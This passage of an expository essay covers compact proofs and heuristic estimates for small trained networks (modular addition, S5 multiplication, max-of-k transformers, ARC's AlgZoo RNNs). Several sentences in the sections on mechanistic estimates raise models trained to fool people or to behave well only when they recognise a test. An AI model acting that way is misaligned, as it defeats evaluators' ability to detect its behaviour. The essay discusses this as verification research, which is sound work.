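| Actual error, by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A bound of 1 or more would be vacuous, because claiming that the layer always outputs zero would do as well. These bounds are informative, but they are 10 to 16 times the actual error. They are this loose because they allow for the worst case, in which the curve moves away from the top of every rectangle as steeply as it can and all the resulting errors add up. In practice, a stretch where the rectangles have too much area often lies next to one where they have too little, so the errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues know of no way to calculate how much they cancel without a lot of computation. Gross told Filan that this was typical, and that whenever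 a proof could not be compressed further, there turned out to be something about the network that Gross had not understood. In this case, we know which points on the circle the neurons use but not why those points approximate the integral so well.

The bound also covers only one step of the computation. Yip and colleagues leave for future work a bound on the logits that neglects no terms. A rough calculation suggests that the present bounds are too loose to prove accuracy. If a = b and the four frequencies count equally, the right answer leads its closest rival by 4 − 1.9 = 2.1. Errors within the proved bounds could together change this lead by as much as 2.8, while the actual errors could change it by only about 0.2.

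In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and for 82% of these the actual errors were all below 0.1. The median bound in these cases was a little under half the vacuous level.

The work also corrected the pizza account. In that account, the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| makes the scores at each frequency nearly equal for some values of a − b. If a is 27 more than b, for instance, the factor for frequency 12 falls to 0.03. Yet the pizza formula explains only 86% of the variation in the real network's logits, while the same formula without the factor explains 98%. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)). This term favours the right answer most strongly where the main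 term is weakest.

### Multiplying permutations

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called S₅. Multiplying two rearrangements, or permutations, means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition. A network for this task receives two permutations x and y and must output their product, so it has 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

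In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on S₅, each with a single layer of 128 ReLU neurons. Two earlier teams had proposed different explanations of such networks. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix and multiplies the matrices, but they did not explain how ReLU neurons could do this. Stander and colleagues argued that the network works with cosets, sets such as "all permutations that move object 2 to place 4". They had noticed that a neuron's weights are nearly the same for all members of such a set.

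Both teams had found real properties of individual neurons but missed how the neurons work together, which is easiest to see with a geometric figure. A tetrahedron has four evenly spaced corners in three dimensions, and the corresponding figure in four dimensions has five. Every permutation of five objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves these corners in the same way. The most common circuit has one or more neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of corners. All of these neurons measure the corners along one fixed direction, which we can think of as height.

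When the contributions of all the pairs are added up, the score of a proposed answer z depends only on the combined permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves every corner in place if z is right and moves some of them otherwise. Up to scaling, the score is a constant minus 5/4 of the total height gained by the corners that move upward. The heights always add up to the same total, so if all five are different, any permutation that moves corners must raise at least one of them and lower the score. The right answer therefore has the highest score, by the same margin for every x and y.

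The networks also learn circuits based on larger sets of points. S₅ has two four-dimensional representations, which are ways of turning its permutations into matrices. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one much more often than the other, and the sizes of the circuits explain why. The one they learn more often needs only 5 points, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

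### From the symmetry to a proof

Wu and colleagues first construct an idealised network that follows this description exactly. Because of the symmetry, one run of the idealised network gives its margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one, for all 14,400 inputs. They then bound how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones on each input. If this distance is smaller than the margin, the real network must be right on that input. The share of such inputs is a lower bound on accuracy.

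Brute force takes time proportional to the cube of the group's size, and this proof takes time proportional to the square. With 120 permutations, the saving was modest, since the proof took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20 seconds.

The proof showed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The proven bound is near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest, although brute force shows that all of them have essentially 100% accuracy. Among the failures, Wu and colleagues found 45 networks that depart from their explanation. In some, the direction that defines height varies from neuron to neuron, which breaks the symmetry. These networks also have larger weights and a higher loss, so training had probably got stuck in a poor solution. In others, some pairs of corners have no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate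 the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular-addition network approximates an integral.

The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks without these defects and 50.4% for all 100, so the 45 defective networks contributed practically nothing to the overall average. The explanation had failed on almost half the networks, and Wu and colleagues discovered this by trying to prove bounds. All 100 networks have both properties that the earlier teams had described, so checking for those properties would not have distinguished the defective networks from the others.

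### An incomplete explanation that had passed its tests

Wu and colleagues also wrote a proof based on the coset explanation, with running time of the same order. Its bound was 0% in every experiment. The idealised coset network has a positive margin, but the bound on its distance from the real network is larger than that margin. The coset explanation specifies where a neuron's two inputs cancel, which many different weights would satisfy. It doesn't determine how large their sum is elsewhere, so the proof has to assume the worst case. The explanation also leaves out the bias of the last layer, which is large in practice. Wu and colleagues therefore trained networks without this bias to give the coset proof a better chance, but its bound was still vacuous.

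Stander and colleagues tested their explanation by intervening in the network, for example by reversing the sign of some weights, and the results fitted it. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks for addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are zero alone and the whole group. It therefore has no useful cosets, and these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. The table compares the networks' accuracy with the figures Stander and colleagues reported for S₅.

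| Intervention | S₅ | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results match, so they can't be evidence for cosets in particular. The result in the last row follows from the fact that ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. In the S₅ circuit, the x/2 parts add up to zero across the neurons, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles the network's output, which makes a correct answer more confident. Similarly, in modular addition, the x/2 part of the integral is zero.

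Compact proofs are better at confirming an explanation than at refuting one. A tight bound is strong evidence, because the proof holds whatever its author believed about the network. A vacuous bound may only mean that someone turned a good explanation into a proof clumsily, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset proof may have been harsher than necessary. The 0% bound also doesn't mean that Stander and colleagues were wrong about the neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that weights with both the matrix property and the coset property from the earlier accounts must have the form that their own account gives to a single neuron. Neither earlier account included the arrangement of neurons into complete sets of pairs with a common direction, and the symmetry depends on that arrangement.

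### What other tasks lack

These tasks are exactly symmetric, so a single run can stand in for 14,400. A formula gives the right answer, and there are few enough inputs to measure by brute force exactly how loose each bound is. Researchers could also build on published explanations of the algorithms. Even so, Yip and colleagues call their approach highly labour-intensive and doubt that it can be practical without automated tools.

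Small changes to the task make the results worse. Wu and colleagues' explanation did not fit 48% of the networks for S₄, the group of permutations of four objects, or 78% of those for A₅, which contains half of the permutations in S₅. Some of the remaining networks still received non-vacuous bounds. Even for S₅, Wu and colleagues could not get a meaningful bound on the loss, which, unlike accuracy, depends on how confident the network is. They had designed their methods for accuracy and think that a good bound on the loss would need new ones.

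Filan doubted that the lesson would carry over to language, which is not very symmetric. Gross replied that the useful part of the symmetry is a more general property, that the network treats inputs alike when they differ only in ways that don't matter. Synonyms might be an example. For current language models, Gross expected that a proof could merge cases as similar as two capitalisations of the same word without becoming vacuous, but that most interpretations more complicated than that would make the bound vacuous.

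Ladner and Althoff's measurements suggest that synonyms are a poor substitute for an exact symmetry. They listed the 20 strongest features of a sentence before and after a change of wording, and measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In GPT-2, an attack that replaced one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap across layers from 1 to 0.37 for one type of feature and to 0.79 for another. When a language model rephrased the sentence, the averages were 0.13 and 0.54. A proof that treated such sentences as one case would have to count most of this difference as error.

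The crosscoder proof for the story-writing model has no exact symmetry to rely on either. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* gives the recursion behind its vacuous bound. If the crosscoder's description of the activations has an error of at most ε before a layer, and the layer stretches differences by a factor of at most K, then the error after the layer is at most Kε plus the error in describing the layer itself. Even without worst-case assumptions, the description is poor in places. Replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's version preserved more than 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance, but only 13% of the last layer's.

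## Estimating the unexplained part instead of bounding it

We can make a best guess about what the leftover errors do, instead of assuming that each one does as much damage as it can. The coin-flip calculation for the max-of-four transformer was such a guess, and it came close to the real size of the attention error. But the calculation doesn't rule out that the signs agree, and if someone found that they did, we would have to replace the prediction.

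ARC wants to reason about whole networks in this way. Its researchers assume there is no structure until someone points some out, and then revise the estimate. They call the result a heuristic explanation or heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it is defeasible, meaning a new observation can overturn its conclusion even if every step was reasonable.

### The presumption of independence

Suppose we know the averages of two quantities X and Y and want the average of their product. The exact formula is

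E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. If we know only how much X and Y vary, we can prove that the covariance is no larger than the product of their standard deviations, in either direction. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set it to zero instead. Their default guess is

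E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

until someone points out a reason why X and Y are related. They call this the presumption of independence, and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with an earlier statement of it. If we have to guess at all and know of no connection, we have no more reason to guess a positive covariance than a negative one.

One of their examples is small enough to do by hand. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent random numbers with average 0 and variance 1, and let a circuit multiply z₁ + z₂ by 1 + z₂. The two factors have averages 0 and 1, so the first estimate of the product's average is 0. Then we notice that z₂ appears in both factors, which gives them a covariance equal to the variance of z₂, or 1. Adding this covariance changes the estimate to 0 + 1 = 1, which is exactly right. A worst-case bound that used only the factors' averages and standard deviations would place the product's average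 between −1.41 and 1.41.

The correction can be drastic. A random number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent, we expect roughly N/(ln N)² such pairs below N, and infinitely many in total. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. For x and x + 2, the correction is much milder. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other divisors mostly lower that chance, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

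Christiano and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty. A range may contain unusually few prime pairs by chance, and a heuristic argument can assign a probability to that. There may also be a connection that nobody has noticed, which the probability doesn't cover. The naive argument's 100% probability that there are infinitely many prime pairs leaves out this second kind of uncertainty.

Mathematicians rely on such reasoning where they have no proof. Asked how many of the decimals of π are zeros, they treat the digits as random and answer one in ten. Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, listed this among the statements that mathematicians strongly believed but had not proved as of March 2025. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied group multiplication.)

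Researchers who study circuits in networks make the same kind of assumption, usually without mentioning it. When they conclude from strong weights that one curve detector drives another, they assume that no "anti-curve detector" cancels the signal. ARC points out that researchers consider this reasonable as long as nobody has found such a neuron. In the formula, this means setting the covariance between the earlier detector and all the other inputs to zero.

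### What a heuristic estimator would have to do

All of this is informal, and which connections deserve a correction is often a matter of taste. Christiano and colleagues would like a program to decide. The program would be analogous to a proof checker, which takes a statement and a proposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. Their program, a heuristic estimator, would take a formally defined quantity, such as the average output of a given network, and a set of arguments about it, and return a number. With no arguments it would return a default guess, which each argument could change. It has to accept several arguments at once because none of them is final. For example, Alice may have found a reason to raise the estimate and Bob a reason to lower it.

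The estimates should behave like averages, so the estimate of a constant is that constant and the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates. Adding irrelevant arguments, repeating arguments, or reordering them should not change the estimates. The estimator should presume independence where the arguments give no reason to do otherwise. Finally, it should respect proofs. If someone can prove that a quantity is at least zero, some argument should keep the estimate at zero or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. Otherwise heuristic reasoning would be weaker than proof in places, and could produce estimates we know are impossible.

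A simple estimator can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Suppose it accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The product AB is then 0 or 1, so the estimate is 1/2. The same goes for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). But exactly one of these four products equals 1, so their sum is 1, while the estimates add up to 2. Presuming that A and B are independent gives an estimate of 1/4 for each product, and these estimates correctly add up to 1.

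The best candidate that Christiano and colleagues had in 2022 is cumulant propagation. It works through a circuit one operation at a time and keeps track of averages, covariances and their higher-order relatives, the cumulants, which describe how three or more quantities vary together. An argument is a list of the cumulants that are worth tracking, and the method sets all others to zero. It meets every requirement except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z have average 0 and variance 1, and that we have tracked a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z, but not the one between X and Z. Then

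E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z)

and with the last covariance set to zero, the average of a square comes out as −1.2. The two known covariances in fact force the third to be at least 0.62. A more sensible default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. For covariances, one can always make a repair like this with a moderate amount of extra computation. For higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential amount. Rounding the impossible values up to zero doesn't help much, because it throws away what the calculation had found, and the estimate of a sum may no longer equal the sum of the estimates.

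In 2024, researchers at ARC added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Take the sum of the sixth decimals of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. A digit averages 4.5, so the default estimate is 90. The sixth decimal of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and that of √102 is 4, which lowers it to 90 again. Before computing the second digit, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90.5 on average. If it expected anything else, it should have changed its estimate already. Written out, with G for the estimator, Y for the quantity, Π for a set of arguments and Π′ for some of those arguments, the condition is

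G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

This resembles the law of iterated expectations. A companion condition requires that, by the estimator's own calculation, the error in one estimate be uncorrelated with any other estimate based on arguments the estimator has already used.

A program could cheat to satisfy the equation by recognising questions about its own output and answering them with a special rule. The researchers therefore tried an objective version, in which the errors must average to zero over a specified collection of problems. They tested it on the average product of correlated normal variables and on the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. In both cases they met obstacles even with small and simple sets of arguments, and they gave up that version. This doesn't show that the original requirements contradict each other, but Wu wrote in 2025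 that there was still no satisfactory list of requirements, much less an estimator that met them.

### An estimate for the network that finds the maximum

One can write an estimate for a particular kind of network without a universal estimator. Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, wrote one for a transformer that finds the largest number in a list. ARC presents the estimate as an explanation of the same model that Gross and colleagues studied. The two networks have the same design, but Wu's takes ten numbers instead of four. Wu also estimates a slightly different quantity, the average probability that the network gives to the right answer over lists of ten distinct numbers.

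The calculation goes through the possible maxima one by one. Suppose the maximum is 50. The table of attention scores shows exactly how the score of the 50 and the scores of the smaller numbers are distributed for each possible last token. The attention that the 50 receives is

X / (X + Y₁ + … + Y₉)

where X is the exponential of its own score and the Ys are those of the other nine numbers. In reality these ten quantities are connected, for instance because the numbers in the list all differ. Wu treats them as independent draws from their distributions.

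Wu next estimates the logit of each possible answer. Each logit is the sum of a constant for position and contributions from the 50, the other nine numbers and the direct path. Wu again treats these contributions as independent. For the other nine numbers, Wu also assumes that how much attention a smaller number gets is unrelated to which logits it raises. The distributions of the logits then give an estimate of the average probability of the right answer. To keep the calculation short, Wu stores each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of its values from lowest to highest.

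The cubic proof of Gross and colleagues starts from the same tables, but it uses the smaller number that does the most harm, while Wu's calculation keeps the whole range of smaller numbers, each with its probability. The computation for Wu's calculation also grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and it took about three seconds.

| Method | Length of list | True value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
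| Cubic proof | 4 | 0.9992 | at least 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic proof | 4 | 0.9992 | at least 0.702 |
| Heuristic estimate | 10 | 0.99990 | about 0.99992 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The proofs by Gross and colleagues are about the share of right answers, averaged over 151 networks, whereas the estimate is of the average probability that a single network, which reads longer lists, assigns to the right answer.

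The error of 0.00002 is also less impressive than it looks, because the network is nearly perfect and a guess of 100% would have been almost as close. Wu's second test is more informative. Wu made 100 damaged copies of the network by adding random noise to every weight, and compared the estimate with the measured value for each. The estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high, and Wu was "somewhat satisfied" with the result. A sound lower bound can never exceed the true value, so proofs exclude this kind of error.

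Some of the excess probably comes from storing the distributions so coarsely, because finer storage consistently lowered the estimate. Another likely source is the assumption that attention and content are unrelated. Among the smaller numbers, those just below the maximum get the most attention, and they also raise the scores of the wrong answers that are hardest to beat. A better estimate could account for this covariance, just as accounting for the shared z₂ corrected the first guess in the small example. Wu measured the true values for the damaged copies by running each on 10,000 random inputs, so the experiment doesn't show any advantage over sampling.

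Gross and colleagues themselves suggest that future work might deal with structureless errors by replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones.

### What "mechanistic" means

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now calls such estimates mechanistic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of the programme by one of ARC's researchers, explains the term. A mechanistic estimate never relies on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, one may not infer that a network's average loss is low from its low loss on 100 random inputs, or that two neurons are correlated in general from their rising and falling together on those inputs. The rule also applies to anything built out of the network, however complicated.

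The researcher's example is to estimate an average over the first 2³⁰ whole numbers, about a billion, where each number counts as +1 if it has an even count of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd count. If we work out 1,000 of these values and find 520 plus ones and 480 minus ones, sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate assumes by default that both signs are equally common and that one value carries no information about another. The 1,000 known values then add 40 to the estimated total and the rest add zero, so the estimated average is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

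The two estimates use the same data and differ only in the denominator. Either could be badly wrong. The mechanistic one depends on two assumptions, that the signs balance and that they are unrelated, and only the first had a proof when the researcher wrote. The researcher connects the second to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis implies that the sum of the first N values grows barely faster than √N, as a sum of coin flips would, but it doesn't establish independence in every sense.

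A mechanistic estimate can use random numbers. In the example, one could pick the 1,000 numbers at random, as long as one doesn't generalise from them. Conversely, a program could be deterministic, choosing its test inputs by a fixed formula whose outputs only look random, but as Wu observes, its estimate would still rest on generalising from examples. Wu calls the permitted kind of reasoning deductive and the forbidden kind inductive, but defines both only informally. ARC's researcher also admits there is no clear definition of "mechanistic".

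Nobody can work out from a chatbot's weights how often people ask it for help with homework, so ARC makes a deliberate exception to the rule and accepts samples as evidence about the inputs. It treats inputs and weights differently because training has shaped the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing comparable has shaped the inputs. The rule is needed because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass every sampled test, even though the reason for its bad behaviour elsewhere must be somewhere in its weights.

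### Arguments chosen to mislead

A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we know nothing else, so we estimate A + B + C as 0. If someone then proves that A = 1, the estimate must rise to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Christiano and colleagues conclude that no estimator can guarantee that every argument improves the estimate.

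This leaves room for manipulation. If a sum has 1,000 such terms, half of them positive, a person who wants a high estimate can compute and present only the 500 positive ones. The estimate rises to 500, although the true sum is 0 and every statement is correct. Proofs can't be manipulated this way, because no selection of valid proofs can establish a false bound.

Anyone who suspects a trick can add the missing arguments, and an estimator has to accept them. Christiano and colleagues also want a convincing heuristic argument, such as the one about pairs of primes, to have a formal version that keeps the estimate near the right value no matter how many misleading arguments an opponent adds. Nobody has built an estimator that achieves this in general. Christiano and colleagues describe cases in which selected arguments keep an estimator from ever settling on a value.

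For neural networks, the practical remedy is to leave few choices open when constructing the estimate. Wu notes that the estimate for the maximum-finding network had few adjustable parts, and that its results played no role in choosing them. ARC also scores explanations in bits, so that each arbitrary choice counts against them. Wu had not calculated this score but strongly suspected that the explanation would exceed the number of bits allowed.

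### An estimate without a certificate

Fermat's last theorem is a good test of how far a heuristic argument can go wrong, because we know the answer. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers for n greater than 2. Christiano and colleagues discuss the standard heuristic argument, which treats being a sum of two nth powers and being an nth power as independent properties of a number. It gives a 2.8% chance that any solution exists for n = 4, and 0.14% for n = 5. Checking small cases soon lowers the total for all n above 3 to about 0.01%.

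For n = 3, however, the argument predicts infinitely many solutions with 100% probability, though only about three are expected among the numbers up to a million. There are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The argument fails because the possible solutions are not independent. A formula turns any solution for cubes into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Mathematicians noticed the formula centuries before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, but it was not easy to find.

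Nothing in a heuristic estimate indicates an error like this, because the estimate has neither the bound that comes with a proof nor the margin of error that comes with a sample. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to make its conclusions reliable by searching thoroughly for structure, instead of ruling out all possible structure. This is reasonable when the alternative is a vacuous bound, but less convincing where sampling works. ARC acknowledges that matching the accuracy of sampling on most of the larger networks in *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small trained networks, would be "a major research breakthrough".

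We can test an estimator on networks whose behaviour is known, as Wu did with the damaged copies. If it does well, we have some reason to trust it on the next network, but only by assuming that the next network resembles those in the test. Mechanistic estimates are supposed to avoid that sort of assumption. The assumption would be riskiest for a network that training had led to behave well only when observed.

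### Does every surprising fact have a reason?

ARC's programme assumes that trained networks contain structure to find. This assumption depends on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the no-coincidence principle: if something happens in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Random weights would almost never give a loss as low as a trained network's, so by this principle the trained weights must contain some structure that explains the low loss.

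The principle doesn't apply to facts that are merely true. The first 100,000 decimals of π contain more odd digits than even ones, but random digits would do that about half the time, so there is nothing to explain. By contrast, Chebyshev observed in 1853 that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are almost always ahead of those that leave 1. According to Wu, they fall behind only once among the first 10,000 primes, which would happen about 1% of the time if the two kinds were equally likely. Mathematicians eventually found a heuristic reason. Primes and their powers together should divide evenly between the two remainders, but the square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so the primes themselves have to leave 3 more often.

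The evidence for the principle consists mostly of such cases. Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They judged the arguments themselves, and they warn against taking the figure too seriously. They think the best candidate for a counterexample is the consistency of strong systems of axioms. There are infinitely many possible proofs, so by default one would expect some proof to reach a contradiction, and it is unclear whether any heuristic argument explains why none does.

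To get a claim that someone could refute, Eric Neyman of ARC proposed a computational version in 2025, which Wu's thesis presents. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits in such a way that different inputs always give different outputs. Call a circuit special if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with this ending, and for a random circuit each has a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of producing such an output. We therefore expect about 2ⁿ cases, and the chance of having none is roughly

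exp(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10 this is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. If a circuit is special, that is an outrageous coincidence.

Neyman's conjecture is that a fast program can check the reasons for such coincidences. The program receives a circuit and a hint. For every special circuit there must be a reasonably short hint that makes the program accept it. For 99% of random circuits, no hint may do so. ("Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length grow no faster than some power of the circuit's size.)

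The conjecture requires the program to be right about only 99% of random circuits, so a hint can be a reason to think a circuit is special without being a proof. If the program never accepted a circuit that wasn't special, each hint would be a short proof that its circuit is special. Short proofs for all special circuits would imply that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Because the program can be wrong about a few random circuits, the hint only has to describe some structure that random circuits rarely have.

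Wu thought the conjecture plausible but left it open. If it is false, ARC's researchers would doubt that networks are explainable in their sense, and might change direction. Even if it is true, researchers would still have to get from circuits to trained networks and work out how to find the hint. Cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. It might then be that no fast algorithm can tell a scrambled special circuit from a random one, even though a hint exists.

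ARC's way around this is to watch the training. A developer, unlike someone handed a scrambled network, sees every step that produced it, and each step changes the weights only a little. An explanation could therefore be updated at each step, starting from random weights, which need no explanation. Wu goes further and argues that the explanation may leave out whatever the network doesn't use, because the worst failures would come from information that the model has and its developers lack.

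So far this is a plan without a worked example. The researcher in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) essay suspects that the best way to point out structure is some form of compressed description, such as a short program that would generate the network. But the essay acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

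## Recurrent networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

A trained network small enough to analyze completely is a good toy example for the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of small trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters each. (In the three networks below, every parameter is a weight.) The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but failed to reach a similar understanding of it.

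The 432-parameter network is harder to analyze than the max-of-four transformer, which has 8,320 weights, because it has more nonlinear steps. It applies ReLUs ten times in a row, with each round working on the results of the one before, whereas the transformer's only nonlinear step is the softmax.

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC treats a mechanistic estimate of a network's loss or accuracy as an explanation of the network, and needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. If a network chooses among ten answers, "10% accurate" is a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. For practical purposes, ARC compares an estimate's squared error with the squared error of sampling that uses the same amount of computation. To decide whether an explanation is complete, ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures how coincidental the network's performance still seems to someone who has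 the explanation.

Information theory measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An explanation becomes more surprising each time it relies on something that could easily have been otherwise, such as a weight being positive. ARC compares this surprise to the length of a proof, and the surprise that remains given the explanation to the tightness of the proof's bound. The two kinds of surprise have the advantage of being measured in the same unit.

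ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Each half of the circuit combines the same eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered in between, and a final OR gate joins the two halves. The wiring looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin flip, for a total of 256 bits. The easiest thing to notice is that the last gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output now carries only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The total falls to 1 + 106.25, or about 107 bits. This observation alone would be no use in a proof, since an OR gate can also output FALSE every time.

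The NOT gates follow a pattern too. Each of the eight inputs passes through a NOT gate in exactly one of the two halves, and deeper in the circuit the two halves have matching NOT gates. Checking this takes 15 comparisons, which count as 15 bits. If the AND and OR gates were random, the pattern would make the halves disagree slightly more often than chance, and the final gate would output TRUE 78% of the time instead of 75%. The total is still about 107 bits, less than a tenth of a bit better than before.

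The pattern is useful only in combination with a second one. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Specifying this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates, and shows that one half is the exact negation of the other. On every input, one of the two halves is therefore TRUE, and nothing remains to be explained. The total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

ARC made the circuit by drawing one half at random and negating it to get the other, so it knows that, barring a fluke, there is no better explanation. Drawing both halves and the last gate at random would produce such a mirrored pair about once in 2²³ (8.4 million) attempts. Selecting the circuit therefore took about 23 bits, roughly the amount of surprise in the explanation. ARC calls a trained network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select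 the network.

By this standard, a lookup table can be a good explanation. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, there may be no explanation of its answers shorter than the list. If the network also generalises, an explanation of how it does so should have a lower total than the table. The standard doesn't require a proof, so treating the output of a cryptographic hash function as random can be the best explanation available.

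The NOT gates suggest that explanations may be hard to find automatically. ARC has proposed finding them by gradient descent on the total surprise. In the example, 15 bits of observations bring almost no benefit until 7 more bits are added, so a search that keeps only steps that help immediately could easily get stuck at 107 bits.

### The task and the equations

The three networks are recurrent neural networks, or RNNs. An RNN reads its inputs one at a time and uses the same weights at every step. Its memory, called the hidden state, is a list of numbers, one for each neuron. ARC trained these networks to report the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.3, 1.9, −0.4, 1.2, the right answer is the fourth.

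With inputs x₀, x₁ and so on up to xₙ₋₁, the equations are

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A · hₜ + w · xₜ)

logits = B · hₙ

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one input weight per neuron, A holds the weights from each neuron at one step to each neuron at the next, and B maps the final state to one logit per position. There are no biases. A network with d neurons that reads n numbers has d + d² + nd weights, which gives 10 for d = 2 and n = 2, 32 for d = 4 and n = 3, and 432 for d = 16 and n = 10. The inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution.

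### Ten parameters

With two inputs, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC gives weights for a hand-built network that always finds it. The input weights are 1 and −1, so after one step the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), which together record x₀. The weights in A are −1 from each neuron to itself and 1 to the other. After the second step the neurons hold

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

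and B turns these into logits of x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second. For the inputs 3 and 5 the logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network has the same arrangement of signs but less tidy weights. One can rescale its neurons, without changing any output, so that the input weights are again exactly 1 and −1. Each neuron's weight to itself is then between −1 and 0, and its weight to the other neuron is at least 1. Suppose that x₀ is positive. After the second step the neurons hold

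ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀) and ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁)

with p at most 1 and r at least 1. The lead of the second position's logit over the first's is v times the second neuron minus u times the first, for some positive numbers u and v. Which neurons are on depends on where x₁ lies:

| Position of x₁ | Neurons on | Lead of the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Below p·x₀ | second | v(r·x₀ − x₁), always positive |
| Between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | both | (up + vr)·x₀ − (u + v)·x₁ |
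| Above r·x₀ | first | −u(x₁ − p·x₀), always negative |

Each row is a linear region, a set of inputs for which the same neurons are on and the network reduces to one linear formula. The network is right in the top row, where x₁ is the smaller number and the lead is positive, and in the bottom row, where x₁ is the larger number and the lead is negative. In the middle row, which contains the close cases, the network is right on every input only if up + vr equals u + v. Negative values of x₀ give three more regions of the same kind, and the middle one has its own near-equality.

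In both middle regions, the two coefficients of the trained network agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The line at which the network switches its answer therefore has a slope of 1 give or take 1/2,048. An error of that size in the slope turns the line by half as much, 1/4,096 of a radian. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the line is slightly off in two directions, so the share of wrong answers is

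2 · (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1 in 13,000

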